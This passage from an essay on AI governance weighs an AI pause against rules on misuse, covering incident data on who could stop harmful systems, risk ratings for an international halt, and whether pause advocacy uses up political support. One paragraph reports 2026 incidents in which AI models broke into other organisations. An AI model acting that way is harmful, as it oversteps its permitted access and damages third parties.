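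#### Who can order a restriction

Even where a restriction would work, someone needs the power to impose it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and he kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it but didn't, Perez found that legal authority or a suitable institution was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system.

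Reported incidents aren't a random sample, and the language models may have misjudged some of them. Still, the pattern suggests that controls on fraud need new legal powers more than new technology. Perez also examined forty laws and other instruments on AI governance and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system could resume.

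Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse and loss of control as low under the widest kind of pause, an international halt on developing and deploying frontier AI, and as high under the present light regulation. The low ratings assume that the halt works. Barnett and Scher also list delayed benefits from AI and the difficulty of arranging the halt among its drawbacks. If governments can barely agree to stop training, limits on deployment may have to start with one country or one model, where substitution is a bigger problem.

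### Does a pause use up political support?

The complaint that talk of a pause distracts people from fraud leads to a broader *opportunity-cost argument*. Governments have limited time and the public has limited patience, so advocating for a pause may leave less of both for rules against fraud and hacking, which would help people now.

The argument assumes that support for one policy reduces support for the other. Grace questions a similar assumption about pauses. She describes people who implicitly believe that we have a limited amount of "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, and shouldn't use it too early. She thinks pausing once is at least as likely to build support for pausing again.

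A reader replied to her that strict Covid-19 measures may have made people less willing to accept such measures in another pandemic. Someone else answered that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research. This suggests that a training-only pause would lose less public support than one that also takes away tools people use every day. But it would still lose support if people thought it had achieved nothing, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of pausing too early.

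Public support for controlling AI has also changed with events, which suggests that it isn't a fixed stock. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that safety campaigners gained wider support after a series of incidents in 2026, including break-ins at other organisations by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The same incidents could increase support for limits on both training and deployment.

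A company's lead over its competitors is much more like a fixed stock. If a company is four months ahead and pauses alone for three, it has about one month of lead left, and it can't use those three months again for a later pause. People who worry about pausing too early often have this in mind. It is a good reason for a single company to time its pause carefully, but it applies much less to an international pause, where the competitors stop too.

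One law can also cover both misuse and pacing. Amodei's proposals for US legislation include both, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents them as a minimum. Testing before release would help against misuse whether or not anyone paused training. But a broader law gives its opponents more to object to, and legislators might drop the least popular part to save the rest.

The anonymous researcher who favoured conditional pauses also worried that public pressure from campaigns might push companies towards safety work that looks good instead of work that helps, and that a heated controversy might prevent governments from acting at all. Bostrom sees similar dangers, but also suggests that calls for a pause could increase funding for safety work, because it is a more acceptable alternative to a pause. We don't have evidence that settles which effect is bigger, and the answer may differ between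 countries.

A small campaign group has to choose between causes even if political support as a whole can grow, because its staff can't work on everything. Suppose a year's campaigning has a 2% chance of winning a pause at level two, which is 20 units better than no pause in the table. The expected gain is 0.4 units. If the same effort has a 20% chance of winning a law that prevents 3 units of misuse, the expected gain is 0.6 units, and the group should work on misuse. If the chance of winning the pause is 4% instead, the expected gain from that campaign rises to 0.8 units, and the pause is the better cause. Neither calculation shows whether a pause would work once a government had adopted it.
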